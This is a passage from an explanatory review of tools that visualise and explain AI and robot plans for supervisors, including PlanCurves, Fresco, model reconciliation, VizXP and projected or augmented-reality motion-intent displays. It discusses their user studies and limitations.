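The top of the screen shows a Gantt chart with the bars grouped by robot. Below it, each robot has a curve of connected dots. Each dot represents the robot's state after an action, such as its position, the time and the valve it is operating. The program bends the curves so that similar states lie close together. In one of the paper's examples, two ground robots start side by side and follow the same route for the first part of the plan, so their curves run together. Later, the curves of two drones approach each other where the drones will meet.

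To decide how similar two states are, the program compares them feature by feature and takes a weighted average:

d(x, y) = Σ w_f · δ_f(x, y) / Σ w_f

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, and δ_f(x, y) is the difference between states x and y on that feature, from 0 to 1. For a number such as time or position, the program scales the difference to fit this range. For a category such as the robot's name, the difference is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't.

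Suppose a plan lasts 100 minutes on a site 100 metres long. One robot passes a point, and 20 minutes later another robot passes a point 10 metres away. The two events differ by 0.2 in time and 0.1 in position, and a difference in robot counts as 1. With weights of 1 for time, 2 for position and 1 for robot, the distance between the events is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.35.

The user sets the weights with sliders, and the weights can change which states look close. The table compares two pairs of states, in one of which two robots are 40 metres apart at the same moment.

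| | Time difference | Position difference | Distance, weights 1, 2, 1 | Distance, weights 5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m apart, 20 minutes apart | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 40 m apart, same moment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The first set of weights makes the robots that pass 20 minutes apart look closer, while giving time more weight makes the robots that are on the site together look closer. Both pictures are valid, but a supervisor looking for collisions needs the second and has to know which slider to move. If the time weight is zero, two robots that use the same spot an hour apart will appear to meet.

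Because the robot's name has its own weight, two robots that collide are still 0.25 apart when the weights are 1, 2 and 1. A single robot that has moved 30 metres in 40 minutes is also 0.25 from where it was, so the supervisor can't read a gap between two curves as a distance in metres. By default, when the user gives no rules about features, the program uses only time and the robot's name, and the curves contain no information about position.

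### What the flat picture distorts

Once it has the distance between every pair of states, PlanCurves uses multidimensional scaling to position the states on the screen so that the distances between them match the computed ones as closely as possible. The match is usually imperfect. For example, four robots at the same spot at the same moment would each be 0.25 from the other three, but at most three points on a flat screen can be equally far apart. Some pairs of robots therefore have to look closer together than others, although the plan contains no such difference.

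*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) describes two kinds of error in such projections. False neighbours are close on the screen but not in the data, and missing neighbours are close in the data but not on the screen. A false neighbour would waste a few seconds of the supervisor's time with the map, but a missing neighbour could hide a collision. Ros and colleagues propose showing the distortion with a program that divides the space between the dots into triangles and colours each one red where the projection has stretched it and blue where it has squeezed it. The calculation needs only the distances between states, so PlanCurves could use it.

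The axes of the picture have no meaning either, and the same plan can come out rotated or mirrored. Le Bras and colleagues saw this when they compared five planning programs' plans for one puzzle. Some of the plans were almost identical, but their curves appeared upside down. PlanCurves extends a technique from *Time Curves* (2015), in which Bach, Shi and colleagues warn that curves from separate projections can't be compared accurately. To compare two brain scans, they computed the distances between all the states of both and projected them together. The same step would make plans easier to compare.

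A bad choice of features can mislead viewers more than the projection does. Bach and colleagues drew a curve of world temperature from an animated map covering 1884 to 2012, and the end of the curve bent back towards the beginning, wrongly suggesting a return to 19th-century temperatures. This happened because their program compared the maps in greyscale, where the dark blue of cold years looked like the dark red of hot ones. Similarly, if a supervisor left out height, a drone hovering over a robot would seem to touch it.

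Each dot on a curve marks the end of an action, and the line between two dots only connects them, so the curves also pass through places the plan has no information about. If a robot drives from one end of the site to the other in a single action, it may pass close to another robot with no dot to show it. PlanCurves can fill in the route with its own path-finding program if the user supplies a list of neighbouring points. This gives a better picture, but the robot may take a different route from the one shown. A separate map shows where each robot should be at a chosen time, but it too assumes that robots move in a straight line between states.

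Neither this paper nor the two-page demonstration paper that Le Bras and colleagues published the same year reports a test with users. The best evidence that people can read such curves comes from one neuroscientist who worked with Bach and colleagues for two months and seemed to grasp the idea at once. She was an expert looking at her own data, and Bach and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that is just driving and one performing a delicate manoeuvre get identical dots, and that the program doesn't represent which actions depend on each other, so it can't help answer questions about why.

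A supervisor who only needs to know whether robots will collide can use a more direct method. In *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022) divide the plan into a few periods, chosen so that no two paths touch within a period, and draw one picture for each. If one robot crosses square A in minute 2 and another in minute 6, a single picture would show their paths crossing, but two pictures, divided at minute 4, show that the robots are never there together. The supervisor can check each picture by eye without judging distances. However, some safe plans need too many pictures, so the planner has to search for paths that are both safe and easy to divide, which is harder.

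### How much an action helps each goal

*Actor-Focused Interactive Visualization for AI Planning* (Cantareira, Canal and Borgo, 2022) addresses the Gantt chart's other weakness, that it doesn't connect actions to goals. In an earlier study, people who read plans described in words most often asked for summaries and for context, in particular how each action related to the goals. More than a third also asked for something visual.

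Their display keeps the rows and the time axis but draws each action as a round symbol. An icon in the middle shows the type of action, and a bar shows how long it lasts. Coloured arcs around the edge of the circle show which goals the action brings closer, with one colour for each goal. A filled dot beside the symbol means the action completes a goal, and a hollow dot means it undoes one.

To find the arcs, the program estimates how much time each action saves:

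1. It takes the state of the world just after the action.
2. It makes a copy of that state without the action's effects.
3. For one goal at a time, it asks a planner for a plan from each of the two states and notes how long each plan takes.
4. It subtracts the time with the effects from the time without them.

A positive result means that the action brought the goal closer. In the yard, the digger finishes clearing A at minute 3, and the block can be in place nine minutes later. If A still held its rubble at minute 3, the digger would have to clear it again and delivery would take 12 more minutes, so clearing A saved three minutes.

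| Action | Time to deliver, with its effects | Without its effects | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digger clears A | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 |
| Digger moves to A | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 1 |
| Carrier loads block | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 0 |

The result can also be negative. If the digger had to take a photograph at the gate as well, moving to A would put that goal one minute further away, because the digger would have to come back.

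The estimate measures how much time an action saves, so it can be zero even for an action the plan needs. The last row of the table shows this limit of the method. Loading the block is necessary, but the carrier has seven minutes to spare. If loading failed, the carrier could repeat it while the digger worked, and the block would still arrive on time. The estimate is therefore zero, and the symbol for loading gets no coloured arc.

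This affects how people should read a symbol with no arcs. Cantareira and colleagues give an example in which such symbols revealed a fault. In a plan for two office robots, two actions had no arcs, and one of them undid a goal. One robot was leaving a kitchen shelf and coming straight back because someone had run the planner with the wrong settings. The missing arcs were a good clue there, but in a team where robots often wait for each other, necessary actions may also have no arcs. The causal links, which the display highlights when the user points at a symbol, would help the user distinguish necessary actions from unnecessary ones.

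The arcs also don't show how much time an action saves in total. The program divides the circle in proportion to the time the action saves on each goal. An action that saves three minutes on one goal and one minute on another gets a circle that is three-quarters one colour and one-quarter the other. So an action that saves ten seconds on a single goal gets the same full circle of one colour as an action that saves an hour on that goal.

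The calculation calls the planner twice for each combination of action and goal, so a plan with 100 actions and 10 goals needs 2,000 calls. Cantareira and colleagues limit each call to a quarter of a second and report a total of under five minutes. The planner may not find the fastest plan in that time, and since the estimate is the difference between two plans found this way, a small arc may only reflect chance in the search. Cantareira and colleagues describe the results as approximate and let users switch off the estimate for chosen types of action.

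### Merging symbols when space runs out

On a long plan the symbols would overlap, so the program merges neighbours in the same row into one larger symbol. It starts with the actions whose start times are closest and continues until the symbols fit on the screen. When the user zooms in, the merged symbols separate again.

The merged symbol shows how many actions it contains. If they are all of one type, it keeps that type's icon. If they are of different types within one category, such as several ways of communicating, it shows the category's icon. If they have nothing in common, it shows an asterisk. Users can instead choose a circular icon divided into four parts, each of which fills up according to the number of actions in one category.

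The program draws arcs for the whole group as if it were a single action, and shows the group's duration as a bar from the start of the first action to the end of the last. Both choices can hide problems. If the office robot's pointless trip were grouped with some useful actions, leaving the shelf and returning to it would cancel out, and the group would look normal. The bar would also hide any time a robot spent waiting between two actions in the group. The user has to zoom in to find such problems, and the merged symbol may not show where to look.

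### A queue for the lander

In the paper's main example, four rovers on another planet have 11 goals between them, all of which involve collecting samples or images and sending the data to a lander. The display shows that one rover takes all the pictures, another works towards several goals, and the other two work mainly towards one goal each and spend long periods waiting.

The rovers tend to be idle while another rover is sending data. A user who knows that sending data occupies the lander can ask the program to highlight every action that involves the lander. These actions form an almost unbroken series from the tenth second onwards, which shows that the rovers were waiting for the lander. Adding a second lander shortened the plan from 137 seconds to 93.

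The example shows that a timeline can reveal more than what each robot will do, since it led to an equipment change that shortened the plan by about a third. The new symbols only partly explain this result. The user found the bottleneck by noticing empty space and then selecting one object. A Gantt chart with a row for the lander would have shown the same bottleneck as a row with almost no gaps. The user also already knew how the lander worked. Cantareira and colleagues present the example as an illustration of what the tool can do, and didn't test whether other people would find the cause.

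### Two studies of the symbols

Two studies tested whether people could read the display. Of the nine participants in the pilot, four knew about AI planning and the other five had a background in computer science. Everyone could say when an action took place and which of several objects a robot picked up first, and eight of the nine could say when a goal was complete. Merged symbols were much harder to read. Only five of the nine (56%) could say how many times a certain action occurred in a plan with groups. In an optional, more complex task, 63% found the group that contained a given action.

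With nine people, these figures are very uncertain, but the two lowest scores both came from tasks about groups. A plausible reason is that the number in a merged symbol counts all the actions inside it, so an asterisk with a 5 on it doesn't show how many of the five are photographs. Large plans need merging, and a fleet of 80 robots would need a lot of it.

The second study compared the symbols with a Gantt chart. Most of its 39 participants were between 18 and 22 years old, and only one was an expert in planning. Each person worked through four plans for a pair of office robots, two with a Gantt chart and two with the symbols. Each plan had 16 to 20 actions and three goals. For each plan, people put the goals in the order the robots achieved them and answered a question about a detail, such as which robot performed an action.

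| | Gantt chart | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Order of goals correct | 75.6% | 79.5% |
| Question about a detail correct | 96% | 96% |
| Average time per plan | 212 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 3.38 |
| Chose it as the more useful | 15% | 69% |

For the order of goals, the percentages correspond to 59 right answers out of 78 with the Gantt chart and 62 with the symbols. Cantareira and colleagues report no significance test for this gap, and chance could easily produce a difference of three answers. The gap also comes entirely from the first of the two Gantt chart plans, which 27 people got right. On the second, 32 were right, as many as on the symbol plan with more right answers. Each plan was shown with only one kind of display, so the first Gantt chart plan may simply have been harder.

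The design also made it hard to find a difference between the two pictures, because participants always had the written plan beside the picture and could have worked out the answers from the text. A third condition with the text alone would have shown whether either picture helped. Participants also saw only still images, so they couldn't zoom in on a symbol or point at it to see its causal links, which are a large part of what the tool offers.

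People took about 12% longer with the symbols than with the bars, according to the paper. The symbols were new to them and came with only a short introduction and a key, whereas a row of bars needs little explanation. Practice might remove the difference, but the study was too short to show whether it would.

In the last task, people had to match a written plan to one of several pictures made with the symbols. On the two plans, 69% and 77% chose correctly, far more than would by guessing, so the symbols carry enough information for most people to recognise a plan. The task had no Gantt version, so the results can't show whether the symbols are better than bars.

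### Preference and understanding

Of the 39 participants, 27 found the symbols more useful, six preferred the Gantt chart and six saw no difference. But the two displays came out nearly equal on the scored questions.

Ratings were also a poor guide to understanding in the Ms. Pacman experiment, and two later studies of explanations had similar results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested a program that gave advice about Social Security, the American pension system. Some people received explanations they could apply, and others received empty ones that looked like reasons but contained nothing useful. People were satisfied with the empty explanations too, and satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations clearly raised people's scores but made no significant difference to their answers in the final survey.

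People may still have had a good reason to prefer the symbols, since the arcs show what each action is for and a Gantt chart can't. The arcs are the main thing the symbols add to a Gantt chart, but neither study tested them. The scored questions covered order, timing, number and who did what, but not which goal an action served.

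## Displays of the conditions behind each action

Coloured arcs can show which goal an action brings closer, but not what the action needs or what depends on it. A supervisor who asks why the robot has to clear a square before crossing it is asking about the actions' conditions (their preconditions and effects). The planner already stores these for every action, so a program could draw them.

### Too many conditions to draw

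Suppose the yard has only one square, A, between the gate and the site, and everyone knows that A holds rubble. The robot's plan has five steps: load block, clear A, move to A, move to site, place block. These steps have nine preconditions and five effects, not counting the facts that each action makes false. Each extra square with rubble adds six more conditions, so a plan for ten such squares has 68.

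In *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2017) note that a drawing of every precondition, effect and causal link becomes cluttered even for problems of moderate size. They ran into this with Mr. Jones, a meeting-room assistant at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. One of its planning problems covers the steps of a group decision, which are collecting people's input, comparing the alternatives, asking for preferences and ranking the options.

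The plan viewer Fresco shows an action's causal links only when the user asks about that action. It also shows all the plan's conditions in one view, with preconditions in blue, facts an action makes true in green and facts it makes false in red. Conditions the plan doesn't depend on are grey. In the published example, 11 of the 30 conditions are grey.

### How Fresco chooses what to grey out

A plan is optimal if it reaches the goal with the lowest possible total on some measure, often the number of actions. Fresco greys out a condition if the plan would still be optimal without it. To find these conditions, the program copies the planning problem and removes everything except the goal, including the actions' preconditions and effects and the facts that are true at the start. It then searches for the smallest set of conditions that makes the plan optimal again when restored, and greys out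 the rest.

In the yard with one square, "move to A" has to keep its precondition that A is free of rubble. Without it, the robot could skip "clear A" and deliver the block in four steps, so the five-step plan would no longer be optimal. "Clear A" also has a precondition, that A holds rubble, but removing that one doesn't make a shorter plan possible.

| Action | Conditions that stay in colour | Conditions that turn grey |
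|---|---|---|
| Load block | Effect: block is on the robot | Robot is at the gate; block is at the gate |
| Clear A | Effect: A is free of rubble | Robot is next to A; A holds rubble |
| Move to A | A is free of rubble; effect: robot is on A | Robot is next to A |
| Move to site | Robot is on A; effect: robot is at the site | None |
| Place block | Robot is at the site; block is on the robot; effect: block is at the site | None |

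Nine of the 14 conditions stay in colour, and they form the chain of causal links that makes each step necessary. A supervisor can use them to see whether the robot could skip a step.

The greyed-out display is less useful to a supervisor who wonders what could go wrong. Grey means that a condition doesn't help to make the plan optimal, but the robot may still need it. Here, all five grey conditions are true at the start, and the robot relies on them. If someone has moved the block away from the gate, the plan fails at its first step, and the display has greyed out the condition that would have prompted the supervisor to check.

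The smallest set may also leave out a genuine reason. Suppose that clearing A also levels the ground, and that the robot can move only onto level ground that is free of rubble. Either requirement alone makes "clear A" necessary, so the program keeps one and greys out the other. If it keeps the rubble requirement, a supervisor might ask a colleague to shovel the rubble away and expect the robot to cross, although the ground is still uneven. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several smallest sets and suggest learning which one a user prefers. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that people value such sets differently even when the sets are equivalent in theory.

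The test also does little to explain why the robot didn't take other routes. If taking the gravel road is a separate action, it has no effects in the stripped copy, and the program doesn't need to restore them. The plan across the yard is then optimal because the copy contains no other way to the site. The display can show why the robot clears A once it has decided to cross, but not why it isn't using the road.

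### Alternative plans side by side

Fresco can show the best few plans for the same problem so that people can compare them. The published example shows three. Chakraborti and colleagues reason that people often can't state all their preferences in advance, but can recognise a plan they like when they see it.

Gopalakrishnan and Kambhampati object to this, as they do to Gantt charts, because people must compare the plans action by action. Their own display maps the whole problem, with a dot for every fact and every action. The program pulls related dots together and pushes others apart, then draws each plan as a path across the map, so two ways to deliver a package look visibly different. This worked best for a transport problem, where each city formed its own cluster. In a problem about mixing cocktails, almost everything connects to everything else, so the dots bunched together in the middle.

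A person can read through three plans, but for larger sets, newer tools ask the user to choose between actions instead of whole plans. *Interactive Plan Selection Using Linear Temporal Logic, Disjunctive Action Landmarks* (Chakraborti, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents Lemming, which looks for groups of actions where every plan must include at least one action from the group. The user picks an action from a group, and Lemming filters out the plans that don't include it. In one mode the user builds a plan a few steps at a time, and the developers warn that people may discard plans they would have wanted because they can't see the full set.

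PlanPilot, which Gnad, Hecher and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces*, lets users require or forbid any action that appears in some plans but not all. In a small example about aircraft parts, there are three plans:

- unload a wing, then unload a flap
- unload a wing, load an aileron, then load a wing
- unload a wing, load an aileron, then load a wing tip

Every plan starts by unloading a wing, so the tool doesn't offer that step as a choice. Requiring "unload flap" leaves one plan, and forbidding "load tip" leaves two. The tool can also show how much each choice would reduce the number of plans. It is intended for Airbus, where engineers have spent hours working out by hand how to store and move parts that arrive by cargo plane.

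These tools help people pick a plan, and a supervisor who has picked one knows some of what it contains. But the tools don't explain why the remaining plans need their steps. Fresco's coloured conditions are meant to explain this.

### What Mr. Jones takes the meeting to be

Mr. Jones needs to work out what the people in the room are doing before it can help them. A companion display shows its current estimate. The largest of the display's five panels lists nine tasks the room supports, such as giving visitors a tour, with a probability for each.

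To get these probabilities, the program treats what people have said and done as steps that a plan must contain, in the order they happened. It then works out how well a plan for each task would account for those steps. A button beside each task shows the plan behind its estimate. In one case, this plan also included guesses about who the unidentified people in the room were.

The other four panels show the tasks again as a word cloud sized by probability, the people the system has recognised, pictures from four cameras, and a word cloud of recent speech. If the assistant prepares the room for the wrong task, the panels help people see where the mistake began. For example, the cameras may have missed someone, or the program may have misinterpreted a correct transcript.

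In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues published a two-page demonstration paper with the same title as the 2017 paper. Both papers rely on demonstrations, and neither reports testing this display or Fresco with users. In 2017, the program that chooses the grey conditions still ran separately from the rest of Fresco.

### Starting from what the viewer believes

Fresco's stripped copy in effect represents a viewer who knows only the goal. Real viewers have many other beliefs, some of which may be wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) give the program a second model of the problem, which describes what the viewer believes. The program then looks for the smallest set of corrections to the viewer's model that makes the agent's plan optimal in that model too, a process they call model reconciliation.

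Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan that fails has infinite cost. If π is optimal in the agent's model, and H is the viewer's model, the program looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Each correction must agree with the agent's model. It can add or remove a precondition, an effect, a fact about the initial state, or part of the goal.

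One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck in the arm, drive and put the block down. A viewer who doesn't know that the arm must be tucked in expects the same plan without that step. One correction, "driving requires a tucked arm", is enough to make the robot's plan optimal in the viewer's model.

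This viewer still wrongly believes that the robot can drive with its body raised and that tucking in the arm doesn't lower the body. If they later learn that the robot must lower its body before driving, the plan will look wrong again, because it contains no separate step for lowering it. To prevent this, the program can look for the smallest explanation that will keep the plan making sense whatever else the viewer learns about the agent's model. For Fetch, that takes two corrections: driving requires a lowered body, and tucking in the arm lowers it.

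Small explanations can save the viewer a lot of reading. In tests on four block-stacking problems, the two models differed in ten places, but the explanations needed only two or three corrections. In four problems about transporting goods, they needed four or five corrections out of five, so little or nothing could be left out.

These explanations also take time to find. The program may have to try every combination of differences, and ten differences have 1,024 combinations. The search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences. With ten, it took from 48 seconds on the easiest problem to almost two hours on the hardest. Chakraborti and colleagues also tested a faster method that replaces the check for optimality with simpler rules, such as requiring every action to contribute at least one causal link. This method usually found explanations of the same size, but it can't guarantee that the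 plan is optimal in the corrected model.

### People as explainers and as judges

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a follow-up paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their search-and-rescue scenario, a robot inside a damaged building had a better map than its commander outside.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Those free to explain as they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the same kind of minimal explanation as the program.

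In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested, which appeared as changes to their map. Most people who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. But about a third of the time, people asked for an explanation when the route was already optimal on their own map. Model reconciliation assumes that viewers can work out the best plan from whatever they believe, but these people were unsure even though their map showed what they needed.

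### A package that has to pass through a hub

A missing precondition is harder to draw than a route on a map. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) presents a display for both kinds of correction. The display shows the viewer's own plan in two linked views, with the errors marked.

Consider two cities, each with a depot and a hub. A package has to go from the depot in the first city to the depot in the second. Each city has a truck that can drive only within that city, and there is an aeroplane at the first hub. Aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, but the viewer doesn't know this and plans four steps:

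1. Fly the aeroplane from the first hub to the first depot.
2. Load the package.
3. Fly to the second depot.
4. Unload the package.

The agent's plan has nine steps. A truck takes the package to the first hub, the aeroplane carries it to the second, and another truck takes it to the depot, with a loading step and an unloading step for each journey. This is the shortest plan that works, given that the first truck is waiting at the depot and the second at its hub. The plan would also work in the viewer's model, but there it would seem to waste five steps.

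The viewer does not know two preconditions for flying: the aeroplane must take off from a hub, and it must land at one. If the viewer learns only the first, a six-step shortcut still seems possible, in which a truck takes the package to the hub and the aeroplane flies it straight to the second depot. Learning only the second rules out every shortcut, because an aeroplane that starts at a hub and lands only at hubs cannot reach a depot. The smallest explanation is therefore "aeroplanes can land only at hubs".

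The first view shows each action as a box, with bands running in for its preconditions and out for its effects. Kumar and colleagues adapted it from an earlier tool that drew every fact as a line running past all the steps, even the unrelated ones. Their version draws only the bands that enter or leave each action, so longer plans fit. A band is grey if the explanation doesn't affect it, red if it is wrong, yellow if it is a precondition that isn't true, and green if it is a precondition that is true. In the viewer's first step, the band "destination is a hub" would be yellow, because the depot isn't a hub.

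The second view shows the state of the world at a chosen step, with circles for places and icons for trucks, aeroplanes and packages. It highlights the objects involved in an error, in this case the depot where the aeroplane was supposed to land. The program runs the viewer's plan under the agent's rules, and an action whose preconditions aren't met has no effect. The aeroplane therefore stays at the hub, and the package never leaves the depot. This shows the viewer what would have happened, in addition to the broken rule shown in the action view.

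The state view is more useful when the viewer is wrong about a fact rather than a rule. For example, a viewer who is mistaken about where the package starts can see its true location in the picture of the starting state.

Both views show the viewer's plan, not the agent's. A supervisor would learn from them why their own plan fails, but not what the agent will do next. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a further panel could show the agent's plan beside the viewer's.

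### The VizXP study

Kumar and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave half of them VizXP and the other half a text-only version. The VizXP screen also included the explanation's text, so the study tested whether adding pictures to text helps. It used a transport problem much like the one above, with two cities, two aeroplanes, two trucks and one package.

All participants first received a faulty description of the problem. It left out the rule about hubs for half of each group and gave the wrong starting place for the package for the other half. Participants then wrote a plan that worked under the faulty description. The 170 who did this and passed the attention checks received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions about it and corrected their plans.

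The VizXP group answered an average of 5.40 questions correctly and the text group 4.76, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.022). More people in the VizXP group also corrected their plans (70.1%, compared with 62.7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

Kumar and colleagues expect the second difference to become significant in a larger study if the percentages stay the same. It would be significant with about 310 people in each group, but the percentages might change. They also point out that 11 people answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to correct their plans, which they attribute to slips. That may be right, but using a rule in a plan is also a different skill from understanding it, and supervisors need to be able to use the rules when they change a robot's instructions.

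The paper gives separate results for people with a background in computer science, and the results for everyone else follow from the totals.

| | VizXP | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science background, number of people | 30 | 41 |
| Questions correct, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.34 |
| Plan corrected | 80.0% | 58.5% |
| No such background, number of people | 57 | 42 |
| Questions correct, out of 7 | 5.40 | 5.17 |
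| Plan corrected | 64.9% | 66.7% |

Most of the advantage of VizXP comes from the computer scientists, mainly from the low scores of those who had only text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that computer scientists may find such diagrams familiar. But that wouldn't explain why computer scientists with text scored lower than other people with text, so chance may have played a part. The pictures made almost no difference for people without a computer science background, who are closer to the practitioners such displays are meant for.

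### Who got through the filter

The explanation program needs a description of what the viewer believes, so Kumar and colleagues first taught people a false belief and then checked that they had learned it. People passed if they could write a plan that worked under the faulty description. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this favours people who can already plan. This check and the attention checks together removed similar numbers from both groups (13 with VizXP and 17 with text), so the planning check probably didn't create the difference between them. But the results don't show how the display would work for people who can't write such a plan, including some supervisors.

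Some people who passed the filter may also not have understood the problem. They could press a button to test a plan and see its errors, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that a fair number succeeded by trial and error. The VizXP group saw their test results in VizXP itself, so they had practised with the pictures and may have learned more about the problem before they saw the explanation.

Passing didn't prove that a person held the false belief, either. A plan that sends the package through both hubs works whether or not aeroplanes have to use hubs. Someone who guessed that rule from the word "hub" could have written the plan at the start and handed it in again at the end, without needing the explanation.

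### Finding out what a viewer believes

Outside a study, where researchers haven't given the viewer a particular false belief, the viewer's misunderstandings aren't known in advance. Kumar and colleagues call finding the viewer's model an open problem. A display of typical traces avoids this problem because it shows everyone the same runs.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that finds an explanation that works for every model the viewer might have. If a supervisor may or may not know about the hubs, the explanation has to mention them, so not knowing the viewer makes the explanation longer. The paper also questions whether explanations need to prove that a plan is optimal. For systems that mix separate steps with continuous change, no program can always find the optimal plan.

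*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) describes a method that learns from people's ratings which explanations they need, without using the written model. In one test, a robot took a box to an inspection station because the box was fragile and fragile boxes need inspection. A program trained on ratings from 38 people predicted that the rule about fragile boxes would be enough explanation, since people could infer that this box was fragile. This explanation was shorter than the shortest one model reconciliation would give, because model reconciliation doesn't account for viewers inferring a missing fact.

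A viewer's question can also reveal what they believe. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't pick up the greenish cup, they must think the robot has detected one. A language model compares the question with the robot's records to find the mismatch: the robot may have no record of that kind of object, it may not have detected this one, it may lack the skill, or a precondition may not yet be met.

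In tests on recorded situations, the system's explanations were always correct when an object was missing from the robot's records, and correct 79% of the time when a precondition was unmet. Some errors came from the robot's labels. For example, the robot stored a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

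This approach depends on people asking questions, and a supervisor who doesn't know the rule about hubs has no reason to ask about it until the agent's plan looks strange. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built a system that answers questions about conflicts between goals (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026). In a pilot study, they found that people without expertise often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. They added a program that suggests questions.

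When the agent's model differs from the viewer's, the agent's may be the wrong one. For example, a supervisor may know that someone cleared square A an hour ago when the agent does not. Model reconciliation still allows only corrections that agree with the agent's model, and VizXP marks the viewer's plan as faulty wherever it breaks the agent's rules. In the wheelchair system, however, the user can reply "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the robot changes its record.

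## Showing an agent's next moves during shared work

Someone carrying planks across the yard while a robot drives towards them has only a few seconds to work out what it will do, and their hands and eyes are already busy. They need only the next part of one trace, such as where the robot is about to go or which object it will take, not the other branches of the plan. The shipbuilding display also showed continuations during the run, but its viewers had no other task.

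People signal their next moves to each other with gestures and glances. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* that robots often have difficulty doing this. Designers therefore draw the robot's next moves on the floor or in a headset.

### A path on the floor

*Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments* (Chadalavada, 2016) describes a robotic forklift that projects its route onto the floor. Chadalavada and colleagues first published this display in 2015. A green line shows the path for the next few seconds, and white lines mark the edges of the space the truck will need. The truck's computer tracks the truck's position and redraws the lines as it moves, so they stay in the right place on the floor.

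Thirteen people tested the display. Each walked towards the truck, which drove at up to 0.6 metres per second, and turned aside when they no longer felt comfortable. They did this once with the projector off and once with it on, first with the truck driving straight and then with it making a sharp turn.

| | Projector off | Projector on |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance when people turned aside, truck driving straight | 1.40 m | 2.01 m |
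| Average distance, truck turning | 1.45 m | 1.81 m |

People's ratings of the truck, for qualities such as communication and predictability, rose by an average of 53% on the straight path and 65% on the turn. The distances are more surprising, because one would expect people to come closer to a truck whose path they can see. Chadalavada suggests that people planned their way round it earlier, and the recorded paths include some smooth detours in place of hasty ones. But people may also have been avoiding the bright picture on the floor, which they could do without understanding it. The run with the projector off also always came first, so practice could explain some of the change.

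A second version showed the space the truck would need in the next two seconds as a red zone and the space for the next five as a green zone. The truck stopped if anyone entered the red zone and slowed to a crawl if anyone entered the green one. The thesis describes the green zone as safe to walk in, although the truck was about to drive there. Green correctly indicated that the truck would slow down for people, but someone could easily take it to mean that the truck was going elsewhere.

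Fourteen people compared meeting this version of the truck with meeting another person. They rated the truck's communication about as highly as the person's. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated its reliability one point lower than the person's when they met head-on and about 1.6 points lower at a junction.

### Four pictures of a drone's flight

A line on the floor can't show how high a drone will fly. In *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) used a headset that adds images to the wearer's view of the room. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018), participants had eight minutes to string beads in a given colour order, moving between six workstations. A drone used the same workstations, and participants had to stop work and move away if it came to theirs, so it helped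 to know where the drone would go next.

*Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality* (Szafir, 2019) gives the results of a study that compared four designs with a baseline in which people wore the headset but saw no images. Each design had 12 users. All 60 participants could tell which way the drone was flying because its front always pointed in that direction.

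| Design | What the wearer saw | Usability, from 1 to 7 | Time lost to interruptions, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavPoints | The route as lines and spheres, with timers for each arrival and departure | 6.96 | Less (p < 0.001) |
| Arrow | An arrow flying the route ahead of the drone and leaving a line behind it | 6.67 | Less (p < 0.001) |
| Gaze | A large eye in place of the drone, looking at its next destination | 5.83 | Less (p = 0.003) |
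| Utilities | A small map of the drone's current position, and a pointer when it was out of view | 4.21 | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |

The three designs that saved time all showed where the drone was going, whereas Utilities mainly showed where it was. Someone choosing a workstation needs to know where the drone will go next.

NavPoints was also the only design that people rated significantly clearer than the baseline at communicating the drone's movements. Its timers suited the task because they showed how long a station would stay free. The eye showed only the drone's destination, and one participant who could tell where the drone was heading still said the design "made me very nervous", according to VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a reprinted interview with Szafir.

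The team had also tried drawing virtual walls around the drone's future path to show people where not to walk. In early tests, the walls kept appearing and disappearing as the drone moved, cluttered the view and confused people, so they were less useful than a thin line.

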